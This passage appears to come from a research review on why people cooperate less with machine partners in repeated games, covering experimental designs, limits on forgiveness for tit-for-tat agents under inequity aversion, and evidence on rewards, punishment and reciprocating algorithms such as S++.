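To separate these explanations in a repeated game, an experimenter could have everyone play the same tit-for-tat program and vary three things independently:

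- whether people believe the partner is a person or a machine
- whether another participant or nobody receives its earnings
- whether people know that it copies their last move

If people cooperate less with machines because they doubt a machine will reciprocate, explaining its decision rule should narrow the gap. If the reason is that no person loses money when they exploit a machine, giving its earnings to another participant should narrow the gap. A gap that remained after both changes would suggest that the cause is something about machines themselves, such as people feeling less guilt toward them or believing that they make no sacrifice. None of the experiments above tested all three explanations.

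### Unconditional cooperation and reciprocity

An agent that always cooperates gives a self-interested partner no reason to do the same. It has to rely on the partner's generosity or sense of fairness, which are weakest toward a machine when no person receives its earnings. Wang and colleagues built cooperative GPT-4 agents, and the students who played with them found them trustworthy but still broke most of their agreements with them. However, in *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of participants committed to cooperate and did so when their partner proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was a person or an AI.

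If a person will receive the agent's earnings, its designer can tell the human players. This should make exploiting the agent less attractive, though the evidence comes from one-shot choices.

A reciprocating agent gives its partner a selfish reason to cooperate, so it depends less on the partner's goodwill. But how much it can forgive depends on how the partner feels about earning more than the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent playing generous tit-for-tat can forgive at most a third of defections before a selfish partner gains by defecting. It can forgive more if the partner dislikes being ahead. If such a partner loses β units of utility for each point of lead and doesn't mind being behind, the limit is the smaller of (1 + 5β)/3, which deters occasional defection, and 2/(4 − 5β), which deters constant defection.

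The limit on forgiveness is 89% for a person, based on the average β toward a person that von Schenk and colleagues estimated (0.35). It is about 73% for a machine whose earnings go to a person (β = 0.25) and one third for a machine whose earnings go to nobody (β = 0). These figures are rough, because individuals vary and the estimates come from one-shot games, but they suggest that a machine can forgive less than a person could, especially if nobody receives its earnings.

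The experiment by Makovi and colleagues offers some evidence that people contribute as much with supposed machines as with humans when players can both reward and punish one another. In some conditions, players could pay to do one or both after each round. Rewards alone or punishments alone raised contributions but left the gap between supposed machines and humans in place. The gap disappeared when both were available. When only rewards were available, people who believed their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could give and still earn them. This pattern did not appear when punishment was also possible, even though players used it in only 3% to 4% of cases. The researchers noticed the pattern only after examining the data, so it needs a new test.

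Reciprocity also works only if the partner can see it. The bot that matched its group's average had no detectable effect when players saw only totals. In two-player games, people can learn how a machine responds by playing against it, as they did over 500 rounds with a known extortioner, or from its messages. Anwar and Georgalos found that cooperation with GPT-5.2 was high when people could chat with it.

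When people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, an agent that reciprocates and learns from them may cooperate less in return. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, the S++ algorithm started each game with an aspiration level of 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The level fell as people defected, and it fell further when they knew they were playing a bot. As it fell, S++ became less likely to try for mutual cooperation.
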